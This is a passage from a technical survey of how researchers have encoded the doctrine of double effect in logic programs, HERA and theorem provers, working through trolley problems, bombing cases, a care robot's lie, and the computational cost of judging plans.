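The published rules handle Billy correctly only if he never throws. If he throws just after Suzy's rock has broken the bottle, the first rule still counts him as a cause, because his throw has a shattered bottle as its effect and the bottle is shattered a moment later. The rule doesn't check whether the bottle was already broken. A programmer can avoid this mistake by making an intact bottle a precondition of breaking it, but has to think of this in advance.

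### Prevention

Prevention concerns events that never occurred, so the program has to consider what could have happened. It could simulate the world with and without the act and compare the two. Berreby and colleagues avoid this by following the preconditions and effects in the description, whether or not the events took place. One event prevents another if three things are true:

1. It ends a fluent that the other event needs, either directly or at an earlier step in the chain leading to it.
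2. All the other preconditions of the prevented event hold.
3. The prevented event does not occur.

Stopping the trolley on section 2 prevents a crash on section 4, because the description contains a chain from one section to the next. Under the second requirement, stopping the trolley prevents no crash on section 4 if nobody is there.

Berreby and colleagues state that this requirement guarantees that the prevented event would otherwise have happened. They therefore rely on the but-for idea for prevention, although they rejected it for causes. But their rules do not fully guarantee this, because they do not test whether something else would have broken the chain anyway. Man-in-front, discussed below, shows how this omission can change a verdict.

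### The rules against using a harm

Four rules cover the doctrine's second and third conditions together. Each forbids an act that produces a good effect by means of a bad one. An effect is bad if the act causes an undesirable event or prevents a desirable one, and good if the act causes a desirable event or prevents an undesirable one.

| Bad effect of the act | Good effect reached through it | Can the printed rule apply? |
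|---|---|---|
| Causes an undesirable event | A desirable event occurs | Yes |
| Causes an undesirable event | An undesirable event does not occur | Yes |
| Prevents a desirable event | An undesirable event does not occur | No |
| Prevents a desirable event | A desirable event occurs | No |

The rules for prevented desirable events contradict themselves. They require that the act prevent the desirable event, which means that it never occurs, and also that this same event cause or prevent something else, which under the definitions only an event that occurs can do. As a result, the program has no working rule against, say, keeping a medicine from one patient as a means of saving others. The mistake doesn't affect the trolley cases, where no event is desirable. Only one of the four rules can apply there. Leaving out the time, it reads:

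```
impermissible(A) <- occurs(A), consequence(A,E1), prevents(E1,E2),
                    undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2).
```

An act is impermissible if it leads to an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event.

To test proportionality, Berreby and colleagues give each event a weight equal to the number of people involved in it. The one rule they print forbids an act if it causes an undesirable event that weighs more than a desirable event it also causes. They mention three companion rules without printing them, and the trolley cases need the one that compares a crash the act causes with a crash it prevents. An act is still proportionate when the two weights are equal, so Hank may save five people even if doing so kills five others. Pereira and Saptawijaya's program does not permit this.

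If the companion rules follow the printed pattern, they compare events one pair at a time and never add up the weights. If a programmer described the five workers as separate individuals, the program would then forbid killing two people to save all five, because it would compare the two deaths with only one life saved at a time. The rules also apply only when there is a good effect to compare with the bad one. If the main track were empty, nothing in the program would forbid Hank from throwing the switch and killing John for no reason.

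### Switch and push, step by step

Berreby and colleagues print the stable model for each act in an appendix. In words, the two run as follows.

| Time | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent throws the switch | The agent pushes the man onto section 2 of the main track; the trolley leaves section 0 |
| 1 | The trolley leaves section 0 of the side track | The trolley leaves section 1 |
| 2 | It leaves section 1 | It crashes into the man on section 2 |
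| 3 | It leaves section 2 | – |
| 4 | It crashes into the man on section 3 | – |
| What prevents the crash into the five | Throwing the switch | The crash into the man |
| Verdict | Permissible | Impermissible |

Throwing the switch removes the trolley from section 0 of the main track, and the chain leads from there to section 4, so the switch itself prevents the crash into the five people. The later crash on the side track prevents nothing, because no track leads from there to the five. One death is proportionate to saving five people, and the act passes.

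After the push, the trolley stays on the main track until it hits the man. The crash is an undesirable consequence of the push and prevents another undesirable crash, so the rule against using a harm applies. This verdict depends on treating the crash as a single event that both stops the trolley and kills the man. If the programmer split it into an impact that stops the trolley and a death that follows, the impact alone would not end any right.

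In the trace for the switch, the trolley is in two places at time 1, on section 1 of the main track and section 0 of the side track, because it also runs forward along the main track at time 0. The trace then lists the next run along the main track as overtaken by another event, and the trolley disappears from that track. The only priority that Berreby and colleagues print puts crashes ahead of running on, which doesn't explain this. They presumably ran a version that also gave the side track priority over the main one. Without such a rule, the trolley would continue along both tracks and kill all six people at time 4.

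### Loop and Man-in-front

Berreby and colleagues did not run Loop. The verdicts in this subsection were derived by hand from the printed rules, assuming the missing priority, and are not published results.

For Loop, the only change to the description is that a trolley that continues past section 3 of the side track now reaches section 4 of the main track, where the five are. When Ned throws the switch, the trolley still crashes into the man on section 3 at time 4. But this crash now ends a fluent from which a chain leads to the five on section 4. The crash into the five doesn't occur, so the crash into the man prevents it. Both crashes are undesirable, so the program forbids Ned to throw the switch.

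This is the verdict that Pereira and Saptawijaya list for Loop, and the program reaches it without any new moral rule or label. Only the shape of the track changed. In this respect the program improves on theirs.

The program gives the wrong verdict on Man-in-front, where Jack is on section 2 of the looping track and the heavy rock is behind him on section 3. In the published description, a crash into anyone stops the trolley, so the crash into Jack breaks the chain of events that would kill the five and counts as preventing their deaths. The program therefore forbids Oscar to throw the switch, although the rock would have saved the five without Jack. To get the right verdict, the programmer would have to write a special kind of crash for Jack that leaves the trolley moving.

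### No goal, and no option to watch

The program does not represent what the agent is trying to achieve, so the pilot who also wants the civilians dead would pass its test. Berreby and colleagues hold that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it, so one set of rules is enough for the doctrine's conditions on means and intention unless a programmer models intentions explicitly.

The missing goal also leads the program to forbid acts that the doctrine permits. Suppose that in Bystander a second man is on section 5 of the side track, beyond the first. Hank throws the switch, and the trolley kills the first man and stops, which spares the second. Under the printed rules, Hank may not throw the switch, because the first crash prevents the second and both are undesirable. But Hank's aim is to save the five, and the first man's death doesn't help to save them. The second man was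 in danger only because Hank turned the trolley. A harm is a means only in relation to the agent's goal, and because the program doesn't represent that goal, it treats any harm that happens to prevent another as a means.

A further limit comes from the rule that generates the options. In simplified form it reads:

```
1 { occurs(push), occurs(switch) } 1.
```

The numbers set the minimum and maximum number of acts, so the agent must perform exactly one of the two. A constraint removes any model with an impermissible act. In the published example, this leaves a single stable model, in which the agent throws the switch. Berreby and colleagues had to disable the constraint to obtain the trace for the push.

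Because the agent has to act, the program doesn't show whether Hank may watch. In Loop, both acts are impermissible, so no stable model remains, and the doctrine's answer, that Ned should leave the switch alone, can only be inferred from the lack of a result. Changing the first 1 to a 0 would fix this. Bystander would then have two models, one in which Hank throws the switch and one in which he watches, and Loop would have one, in which Ned watches.

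### What the later work repaired

In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia rewrote the doctrine as one of eight principles that a programmer can apply to the same description. Each act runs in its own simulation and gets its own verdict, so the agent no longer has to choose exactly one. The new version adds up the weights of all the effects, which removes the problem of comparing events in pairs and forbids killing for no reason. It also forbids any act that is in any way bad in itself, whereas under the 2015 rule an act that in itself violated one right and secured another would count as desirable and pass the first condition.

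In the test case, a doctor has three experimental treatments, each given to 100 patients. One of them, Gamma, cures 50 patients, 30 of whom survive only because they receive organs from the 30 patients it kills. The program judged the treatments twice, first counting helpfulness as the good and then respect for the right to life.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Verdict, helpfulness | Verdict, right to life |
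|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | Impermissible | Impermissible |

Gamma has the best balance of cures over deaths, and the framework's utilitarian rule selects it under the helpfulness standard. The doctrine's rules forbid it because the deaths supply the organs. This is a better test than the switch and the push because the case is new and the doctrine gives a different verdict from counting lives.

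The verdict on Alpha is harder to defend. Under the right-to-life standard, an event that involves people and violates no right counts as good. The 65 patients whom Alpha leaves as they were therefore count as a benefit, and its balance rises from minus 5 to plus 60. But proportionality is supposed to weigh an act's harm against the good it does, and Alpha does nothing for these 65 patients.

The 2017 version also dropped prevention, which the trolley cases need, from its rule about means. The rule covers only bad events that cause good ones. Applied by hand to the 2015 trolley world, it doesn't detect that the push uses the man. The program would still forbid the push, but only because it counts the man's death and not the five lives saved. It would forbid the switch for the same reason, unless the programmer added an event in which the five survive.

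*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) returns to prevention, but it is about causation and responsibility and does not apply the doctrine. It treats a failure to act as an event, called an omission, with effects opposite to those of the act. Leaving the switch alone keeps the trolley on the main track and so causes five deaths. Combined with the 2015 approach to proportionality, this would forbid Hank from doing nothing, because he would cause five deaths and prevent one. Ned would have no permissible option. Making omissions explicit therefore does not by itself recover the doctrine's verdicts, since the doctrine's defenders usually treat killing and letting die differently.

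The 2018 paper also brings back the but-for test as a second check. Once the rules have found a causal link, the program reverses the agent's decision, reruns the story and tests whether the outcome changes. But it reverses only decisions, not automatic events. In Man-in-front, the event to remove is the collision with Jack, which is automatic, so the check would not correct that verdict.

Berreby and colleagues did not resolve cases in which one cause prevents another from taking effect or several causes are each sufficient. Sarmiento and colleagues addressed these cases in 2022 using a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the result. In their example, two factories are upstream of a village, and the wastewater from either is enough to make the river water untreatable.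 If both start production at once, both count as causes of the harm under Wright's test, though neither does under the but-for test. If one starts first, only that one is a cause.

The new definition counts a fluent among an event's effects only if the fluent did not already hold, which also solves the problem of Billy's late throw. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that, for trigger conditions in a standard form, their logic program finds exactly the causes that the definition specifies. However, they leave prevention to future work, and in the trolley cases the good effect is the prevention of a crash. The 2017 framework lets a programmer state the aim of an act, but only its rule for Kant's ethics uses this information. The doctrine's rules still treat an intended harm as one that serves as a means, as they did in 2015.

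## Counterfactual tests and the HERA library

Berreby and colleagues rejected the but-for test because it fails when a backup cause, such as Billy's rock, would have produced the same result. Pereira and Saptawijaya adopted the test for their later programs. Martin Mose Bentzen, a philosopher at the Technical University of Denmark, also adopted it, and his work became part of a software library called HERA. In both approaches, a harm counts as a means if the good effect would not have occurred without it. Both use methods from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causation, to determine what would have happened without the harm.

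### Evaluating a counterfactual in a logic program

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. A program cannot evaluate one from its rules alone. In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* (2016), Pereira and Saptawijaya explain this with a program whose only rule is `b <- a`. If `a` is true, then "if `a` had not been true, `b` would not have been true" has a false condition, and ordinary logic counts every conditional with a false condition as true. To get a useful answer, the program has to make `a` false and check whether `b` is still true.

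Their example is a forest fire. Lightning struck a dry forest, the forest burned, and somebody asks whether it would have burned without the lightning. Pearl's procedure has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** The program finds background circumstances that explain what people observed. A storm would explain both the lightning and the fire, but there may have been a barbecue as well.
2. **Action.** The program makes the lightning false and leaves the storm as it was.
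3. **Prediction.** The program derives what follows.

The forest would not have burned if there was only a storm, but it would have burned anyway if there was also a barbecue. The answer depends on which explanation the program adopts in the first step, and the programmer may have to specify which explanations to prefer.

For the second step, the program rewrites the rule `lightning <- storm` as two rules:

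```
lightning <- make(lightning).
lightning <- storm, not make_not(lightning).
```

Adding the fact `make_not(lightning)` blocks the second rule, so the storm no longer produces lightning. Pearl's version calculates probabilities, but this one works only with statements that are true, false or undefined.

Pereira and Saptawijaya built the procedure into a prototype called QUALM. If the lightning struck at time 1 and the present is time 2, QUALM inserts the blocking fact at time 1.01 and can cancel it at 1.02. This lets it change one past event while keeping every fact recorded since.

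### If the man had not been hit

To apply the doctrine, the programmer names a morally wrong effect E and the agent's goal G. The program then evaluates one counterfactual: if E had not happened, G would not have been achieved. If this is valid, E is a means and the act is impermissible; otherwise, E is a side effect.

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming* (2017), apply the test to the two bombers. With the abbreviations written out, the terror bomber's program is:

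```
war_ends <- enemy_terrorized.
enemy_terrorized <- civilians_killed.
civilians_killed <- civilian_target_bombed.
civilian_target_bombed <- terror_bombing.
```

When the program makes `civilians_killed` false, nothing terrorizes the enemy and the war goes on. The killings are a means, so the raid is impermissible. The tactical bomber has different rules:

```
war_ends <- military_target_bombed.
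military_target_bombed <- tactical_bombing.
civilians_killed <- tactical_bombing.
```

Here the war ends even if no civilians die, and the raid is permissible. Neither raid needs the manual label that the 2009 programs would have required.

The program for Loop has the same form:

```
five_saved <- man_hit.
man_hit <- trolley_on_side_track, man_on_side_track.
trolley_on_side_track <- divert.
man_on_side_track.
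```

With `man_hit` made false, the trolley and the man are still on the side track, but the program can no longer derive that the five are saved, so Ned is not permitted to divert the trolley.

Pereira and Saptawijaya do not print a counterfactual program for Footbridge, but one is easy to adapt from their Loop program. The first rule stays the same, because the collision saves the five, and the second becomes `man_hit <- shove`. Without the collision the five die, so Ian is not permitted to shove the man. For Bystander, the first rule of the Loop program becomes `five_saved <- trolley_on_side_track`. Making `man_hit` false then does not affect whether the five are saved, so Hank is permitted to throw the switch.

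The same test handles Man-in-front, which both earlier approaches had trouble with. Even if Jack is described as heavy enough to stop the trolley himself, without the collision with him the trolley would hit the rock and the five would still live. Oscar may therefore throw the switch.

Naming the goal also improves the verdict when the first man's death happens to shield a second man further down the side track. Berreby and colleagues' rules forbid Hank to throw the switch in this case. The counterfactual test permits the act because it checks only whether the death helps to save the five.

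### Is the verdict still written in?

The counterfactual programs do not contain the kind of labels that Berreby and colleagues objected to. Pereira and Saptawijaya say that a constraint against impermissible acts works only if the programmer describes the case in enough detail for the constraint to apply, and that counterfactuals avoid this requirement.

A rule such as `five_saved <- man_hit` now decides the verdict. The programmer still writes the rule by hand, and anyone who knows the test can predict the result from it. But the rule is a claim about how trolleys stop, so even someone who thinks the doctrine is nonsense could check it and agree with it, which nobody could do with the label `i_kill`.

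Berreby and colleagues also complained that every case needed a new program. The best reply is an example from Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*. On a foggy day, the agent can see only part of the side track and takes it to be straight. In simplified form, the important rules are:

```
five_saved <- track_straight, trolley_on_side_track.
five_saved <- track_loops, hit(X), heavy_enough(X).
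track_straight <- foggy.
track_loops <- not foggy.
```

While `foggy` is true, the five are saved as soon as the trolley turns. The collision with the man is a side effect, as in Bystander, so the agent may divert the trolley. When the fog lifts, the program receives `not foggy`. The trolley is now on a looping track, where only the man's body saves the five. The collision is therefore a means of saving them, and the agent may not divert the trolley, although no rule has changed.

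The rules make sense as a record of what the agent believes, although read literally they mean that fog straightens railway tracks. Saptawijaya and Pereira evaluate the test from the agent's point of view, so the agent can defend its decision afterwards. It can argue that diverting was permissible given what it knew in the fog, though it would not have diverted if it had known about the loop.

The programmer still decides which effect to ask about. In the Loop program this is the collision. If someone added `man_dead <- man_hit` and asked about the death instead, the closeness problem would return, and the test would permit Ned to divert the trolley.

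An example with two allied countries also shows that the verdict depends on which counterfactual is tested. The countries carry out a terror bombing together, and killings by either would be enough to terrorize the enemy. By the printed rules, the war would still have ended if only one of them had killed anyone. If the program tested one country at a time, it would therefore classify both countries' killings as mere side effects. Pereira and Saptawijaya treat the raid as a joint act and test what would have happened if neither country had killed anyone. This gives the right verdict, but only because they anticipated the problem.

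The test also covers less of the doctrine than the 2009 programs did. It leaves out the number of people harmed, so in Bystander it would permit Hank to turn the trolley towards a hundred people to save five. It does not check whether the act is wrong in itself or whether the agent wants the harm for its own sake.

Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a separate program that estimates an agent's intention. In their example, a man from the footbridge has died and the agent was on the bridge, but nobody saw a shove. The program calculates the probability of an intentional shove based on whether the agent was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery. It uses a threshold of 0.95 for a verdict of guilty beyond reasonable doubt.

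### Triple effect, and a man in a cart

In 2009, Pereira and Saptawijaya had to describe Loop in two ways to get different verdicts from the two doctrines. The counterfactual version uses one description for both. For triple effect, it adds a further counterfactual, that if nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him. In Loop, the trolley hits the man although nobody pushed him, so the counterfactual is invalid and Ned may divert the trolley. If the loop starts out empty and the man is there only because someone pushed him, the counterfactual is valid and both doctrines forbid the act.

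This is a fairer comparison, but it still uses an extra step as the criterion for intention, so Liao's example of the tray of nuts counts against it.

Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a more elaborate case that exposes another weakness. The man on the loop is too light to stop the trolley, but a heavy cart stands on a bridge above the loop. The agent diverts the trolley, pushes the cart onto the track, and then learns that a heavy man was inside. They hold that double effect forbids this, because the five would not have been saved if the trolley had not hit the man. They argue that triple effect permits it because the agent pushed the cart and not the man.

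The first claim does not follow from the printed rules. They describe the cart as heavy enough to stop the trolley by itself, and the program had already selected pushing it before anyone knew about the man. The cart would have saved the five without him, so his death is a side effect and double effect permits the push too.

The argument from triple effect would permit too much. Suppose the cart were light and the agent pushed it because he knew there was a heavy man inside. The program would still contain no push of the man, so the test would permit the act. Kamm's doctrine forbids it, because the agent put the man on the track in order for the trolley to hit him.

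### Bentzen's semantics and the parts of a HERA model

Bentzen published his version of the doctrine in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016). It represents actions, causes, intentions and utilities, and an act is permissible if these satisfy a certain formula. In a conference abstract, *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016), Bentzen explains that the framework combines Pearl's causal diagrams with the philosopher John Horty's logic of agency.

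Bentzen would reserve the doctrine of double effect for robots in disasters and war. For most civilian robots, including self-driving vehicles, he prefers the stricter principle that a robot should make things better for most of the people involved without making them worse for anyone. In a disaster or a war, a robot may have no such option. He acknowledges that it is difficult to say exactly where to draw the line between the two settings.

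HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) implements this in software. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) calls HERA's description of a situation a causal agency model. The model has six parts, shown here for Bystander.

| Part | What it contains | In Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| A | Actions | a1: throw the switch; a2: refrain |
| C | Possible consequences | c1: the one man dies; c2: the five die |
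| F | An equation for each consequence | c1 := a1; c2 := not a1 |
| I | What the agent intends by each action | By a1: a1 itself, and not c2 |
| u | Utilities, as whole numbers | c1: −1; not c1: +1; c2: −5; not c2: +5 |
| W | The options | Exactly one of the actions |

The equations determine which consequences follow from each option. They cannot be circular, so no two consequences can depend on each other. One thing is a cause of another if both are true and forcing the first to be false makes the second false.

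### The formulas for double effect

Lindner and colleagues split the doctrine into five conditions because they treat intending something good and not intending anything bad as separate requirements. The last column below shows whether throwing the switch meets each condition, assuming that the act itself has a utility of zero.

| Condition | Formula, in words | Throwing the switch |
|---|---|---|
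| The act is good or indifferent | u(a) ≥ 0 | 0 |
| The agent intends nothing bad | u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended c | He intends a1 (0) and not c2 (+5) |
| The agent intends something good | u(c) > 0 for some intended c | Not c2 is worth +5 |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | There is no c that causes a d, where u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0 | Without c1, the five still live |
| The good outweighs the bad | The utilities of everything the act causes add up to more than 0 | −1 + 5 = 4 |

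The act meets all five conditions. Lindner and colleagues do not model Footbridge, but changing one equation is enough to represent it. If c1 stands for the collision that kills the man, c2 := not a1 becomes c2 := not c1. Forcing c1 to be false now kills the five, so something bad is a means to something good, and the fourth condition fails.

The second condition lets HERA distinguish an ordinary tactical bomber from the pilot who also wants the civilians dead, which none of the earlier trolley programs can do. A programmer can add the civilians' deaths to the pilot's intentions, and the second condition then fails even though the deaths are not a means to anything.

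Lindner and colleagues enter this intention in the model themselves; the program does not infer it. For Bystander, they write that the agent "clearly" intends to prevent the five deaths. The software requires only that the list of intentions be consistent, that it include the act, and that the act have some causal influence on every intended consequence.

In HERA, refraining is an action with no consequences. Applied literally, the formula for double effect forbids it, because the formula requires utilities that add up to more than zero. According to the text, double effect permits Hank to refrain, but the table of results lists the same case as "not applicable". The doctrine itself surely allows Ian to leave the man on the footbridge alone. To get this answer, a programmer has to exempt refraining from the conditions that require some good effect.

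### A lie and a sinking boat

Lindner and colleagues also test two dilemmas without trolleys. In one, a care robot tries to get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise by telling him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes it, starts exercising and becomes healthier. The false belief has a utility of −1 and his health has a utility of +5.

The robot does not intend the false belief as an end, and the benefit is larger than the harm. But Mr. Smith would not exercise without the false belief, so the belief is a means to his health and the fourth condition fails. A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself can instead give the act a utility of −1. The lie is still impermissible, but now because the first condition fails.

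In the other dilemma, an overloaded boat is sinking with four people aboard. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, he drowns and the other three live. If they don't, all four drown.

HERA compares double effect with two other principles. The utilitarian principle permits only the options with the greatest total utility. The Pareto principle permits an option unless another is better in some respect and worse in none.

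| Act | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Refrain | Forbidden | Not applicable | Permissible |
| Throw the man overboard | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Refrain | Forbidden | Not applicable | Forbidden |
| Lie to Mr. Smith | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Refrain | Forbidden | Not applicable | Permissible |

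Double effect permits the crew to throw a man overboard. Lindner and colleagues explain that he would have drowned anyway, so throwing him is not a but-for cause of his death. This is true in their model, but the verdict does not depend on it. Suppose he is a strong swimmer and the only person aboard who would have survived the sinking, but he will die if the crew throw him out now. The act then causes his death, but the fourth condition still holds because his absence keeps the boat afloat and his death contributes nothing. The utilities add up to 3 − 1 = 2, and the formula still permits the crew to throw him overboard.

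This is the closeness problem again. The crew's means is removing his body from the boat, but the model assigns negative utility only to his death. Giving the removal a utility of −1 would reverse the verdict.

### The rescue robot

Bentzen designed his semantics for a dilemma from an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues (2014). The University of Edinburgh's course slides, *Machine Ethics*, describe the experiment. A robot called A, for Asimov, protects people who are about to walk into a dangerous area. Other robots stand in for the people. A moves in front of them, which causes slight discomfort and makes them turn away. If two people are at exactly the same distance, A may dither between them and save neither.

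The slides contain no equations, so the following model is an illustration with invented utilities. Action a1 blocks the first person and a2 blocks the second. Blocking someone causes discomfort, worth −1, and keeps that person from harm, worth +10. Anyone who is not blocked comes to harm.

If A chooses a1 and intends to protect the first person, the act meets every condition. The utilities add up to 9. The act does not cause the harm to the second person, which would still occur if A blocked nobody, so that harm does not count against it. By the same reasoning, a2 is also permissible.

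The doctrine therefore removes one possible reason for hesitating, the worry that saving one person means wronging the other. But both acts are permissible and there is no reason to prefer either, so the robot still needs a tie-breaker, such as a coin toss, to decide whom to save.

In the model, the discomfort is a side effect. But people might turn away *because* a robot in their path makes them uncomfortable. The equation for the harm would then depend on the discomfort, which would make it a means, and the fourth condition would forbid the rescue. Because HERA's formula applies to anything with a negative utility, however small, its ban on bad means would forbid causing someone a moment's unease to save that same person from injury. It would also forbid the surgeon's amputation, which the traditional doctrine permits.

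### IMMANUEL

Lindner and colleagues also built IMMANUEL (Interactive Moral Machine Based on Multiple Ethical Principles), a robot that discusses such dilemmas with people. It uses InMoov, an existing robot platform. Its core program takes a causal agency model and a principle, checks the formulas, and returns a verdict and a list of the conditions that the act meets or violates.

This list lets the robot give reasons. The software selects gestures and sentence patterns from a database according to the principle and the failed condition. For example, IMMANUEL can object to the lie to Mr. Smith by saying that "doing so would mean to utilize a bad means." This explanation is accurate in that it identifies the condition that produced the verdict. Human explanations often fail to do this, and most participants in Hauser and colleagues' survey could not. The gestures make the robot appear to be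 thinking but play no part in the calculation.

In experiments, some people found the robot useful for reflecting on their own moral views. Lindner and colleagues suggest using such machines this way, which requires less of the software than acting alone would. A person who rejects IMMANUEL's verdict can look at the failed condition and say whether the mistake is in the principle or in the model.

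### Learning the utilities

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that every model must be built by hand. They take a first step beyond this by allowing the robot to be uncertain about the utilities. In their deliberately absurd example, a robot is uncertain whether it should bake people a cake or kill three of them.

The robot starts with four models, one for each combination of cakes being good or bad and deaths being good or bad, and gives each a probability of 0.25. It then observes people's reactions. Praise for a cake is four times as likely if cakes are good, and disapproval of a death is four times as likely if deaths are bad. After the robot has seen one of each reaction, the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad has a probability of 0.64.

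The robot can then add up the probabilities of all the models in which double effect permits an act. The sum rises from 0.50 to 0.80 for baking and falls from 0.50 to 0.20 for killing. The remaining 0.20 comes from two models in which deaths have positive utility, so the doctrine permits the killings. None of its conditions protects anyone whose death is assigned positive utility, so the modeller's choice of values matters as much here as in a utilitarian calculation. The modeller must also supply the equations and intentions, although Lindner and colleagues hoped to extend the method to both.

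### From single acts to plans

A robot usually carries out a series of actions, and judging them one at a time isn't enough. In the variant of Loop where the loop is empty, turning the trolley onto the loop harms nobody, and shoving a man onto the loop would not put him in the trolley's path if the trolley stayed on the main line. Only the two steps together use his body to stop the trolley.

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel extend ethical principles from single actions to whole plans and study how much computation it takes to judge plans by these principles. A longer treatment, *Evaluation of the moral permissibility of action plans*, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020.

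Lindner and colleagues briefly define several alternatives to double effect used here in slides from 2018. Deontology gives each action a fixed moral value. Under utilitarianism, only consequences matter, and the action must produce the greatest utility. The do-no-harm principle forbids any action that leads to negative consequences, while the do-no-instrumental-harm principle makes an exception for unintended side effects.

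The main differences in difficulty come from what a program has to compare for each principle. For deontology, it can go through the plan once and look up each action, so doubling the plan's length about doubles the time.

A but-for test is harder to apply to a plan. Suppose two steps would each be enough to kill the same man. Leaving out either one does not save him, so a program that tests one step at a time reports that neither caused his death. To avoid this, it has to test leaving out every set of one or more steps. A plan with n steps has 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, which is 1,023 for ten steps and more than a million for twenty.

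Finding the combination that matters may therefore take very long, but checking it is quick, since the program only has to run the plan once without those steps. Questions of this kind, where a short proof can show that the answer is "no," belong to a class called co-NP. The class includes a do-no-harm test that works this way, and also the doctrine's ban on harmful means if the program tests it by removing harms in combination and checking whether the plan still reaches its goal. The conditions on intention add little computation, because the modeller has already listed what the agent intends.

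To show that a plan is permissible under utilitarianism, the program must establish that no other plan leads to a better result. This includes the general problem of whether any plan can reach a given state, which is PSPACE-complete. Such problems need only a moderate amount of memory but can take an enormous amount of time, and most computer scientists believe they are harder than anything in co-NP. Judging a finished plan by double effect is therefore probably easier, in the worst case, than judging it by utilitarianism, because the doctrine doesn't require examining every alternative.

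Judging a plan is also different from finding a permissible one. In *Moral Planning*, a student project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, Benninger (2018) tried several ways of generating plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle.

### Plans with uncertain outcomes

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) point out that the methods of Lindner and colleagues assume the outcome of every action is certain. (This Pereira is Ramon Fraga Pereira, not Luís Moniz Pereira.) Kolker and colleagues' planner works with probabilities and can apply several moral theories at once.

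In their example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and has to survive two hours until the next delivery. If he waits, he has a 60 percent chance of dying in each hour, which leaves him a 16 percent chance of surviving. He could also take insulin from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. There would then be a 60 percent chance that both live, a 15 percent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 percent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 percent chance that both die.

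The planner evaluates each possible outcome in hindsight. An outcome counts against an action if it violates a moral theory and another action would have been less likely to violate it. The planner prefers the course of action least likely to end in such justified regret. Researchers have demonstrated this method with utilitarianism and with lists of duties, and Kolker and colleagues expect it to work with other theories.

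Double effect would need adapting. Carla's death would not be a means, since her insulin is what helps Hal, so the case depends on proportionality. HERA adds up the utilities of what an act causes, and here the act causes only a 25 percent risk that Carla will die. A programmer could multiply each utility by its probability, but would then have to decide how the but-for test treats chance. If Carla dies, whether she would have lived had Hal stayed at home depends on whether she would have needed the insulin that night. Pearl's first step infers such background facts from observations, but HERA's models have no chance events and do not include that step.

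## Double effect as theorem proving: Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017

HERA takes an agent's intentions from a list that the modeller writes, whereas Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, derive them from statements about things such as what the agent believes and what it ought to do. The programmer describes a dilemma as a set of axioms. A theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, then checks the doctrine's conditions against them. They tested the method on versions of Bystander and Footbridge.

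### The owner of the knife

Suppose a detective knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife. Moe owns it, but the detective has not found that out, so he does not know that Moe is the killer. A programmer might write this in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties, with "¬" for "not":

```
knows(detective, killer(owner(knife)))
¬knows(detective, killer(moe))
moe = owner(knife)
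```

First-order logic lets us replace any name with another name for the same thing. If we replace `owner(knife)` with `moe` in the first line, we get `knows(detective, killer(moe))`, which contradicts the second line, even though the three original statements can all be true together.

Logicians call a system extensional if it allows such replacements everywhere. An intensional system (with an "s") can block them inside statements about what somebody knows, believes or intends. For example, if a tactical bomber intends to hit a factory, and the factory is the oldest building in town, it does not follow that he intends to hit the oldest building in town.

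Govindarajulu and Bringsjord raise this objection against Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program and Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual one, both of which are extensional. It is a fair warning to anyone who wants to extend those programs, but it does not undermine their trolley verdicts. Their trolley rules contain no statements about what the agent knows or intends, so the faulty replacement cannot occur in them.

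Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the deontic cognitive event calculus ("deontic" means "concerning obligation"), which adds operators for mental states and duties to the event calculus. `K(a,t,φ)` means that agent a knows at time t that φ is true, and `B`, `D` and `I` do the same for belief, desire and intention. `O(a,t,φ,χ)` means that the agent ought to bring about χ in circumstances φ.

One rule connects these operators. If an agent believes that it is in circumstances φ, believes that φ obliges it to bring about χ, and does have that obligation, then it intends χ. The programmer can therefore state a duty and have the prover derive the intention. The drawback is that the logic cannot represent an agent who recognizes a duty but does not intend to fulfill it.

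Ordinary first-order provers are fast, but would make the mistake about Moe. The prover used here, ShadowProver, replaces each statement about a mental state with a plain symbol before it calls an ordinary prover. The detective's knowledge of the knife's owner might become `p` and his ignorance about Moe `¬q`. These symbols contain no names to substitute, so no contradiction arises. ShadowProver then applies the special rules for the operators and calls the ordinary prover again.

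### Four conditions in symbols

In the table, Γ is the whole description of the dilemma. "Γ ⊢" means that a proof from the description exists, and "Γ ⊬" means that none exists. The agent a performs act α at time t in situation σ. μ(f,y) is the utility of fluent f at time y, which is positive for a good fluent and negative for a bad one. The act starts the fluents in α_I and ends those in α_T. The programmer chooses a threshold γ and a horizon H, the last moment that counts.

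| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | `Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a,α), t))` | Nothing forbids the act |
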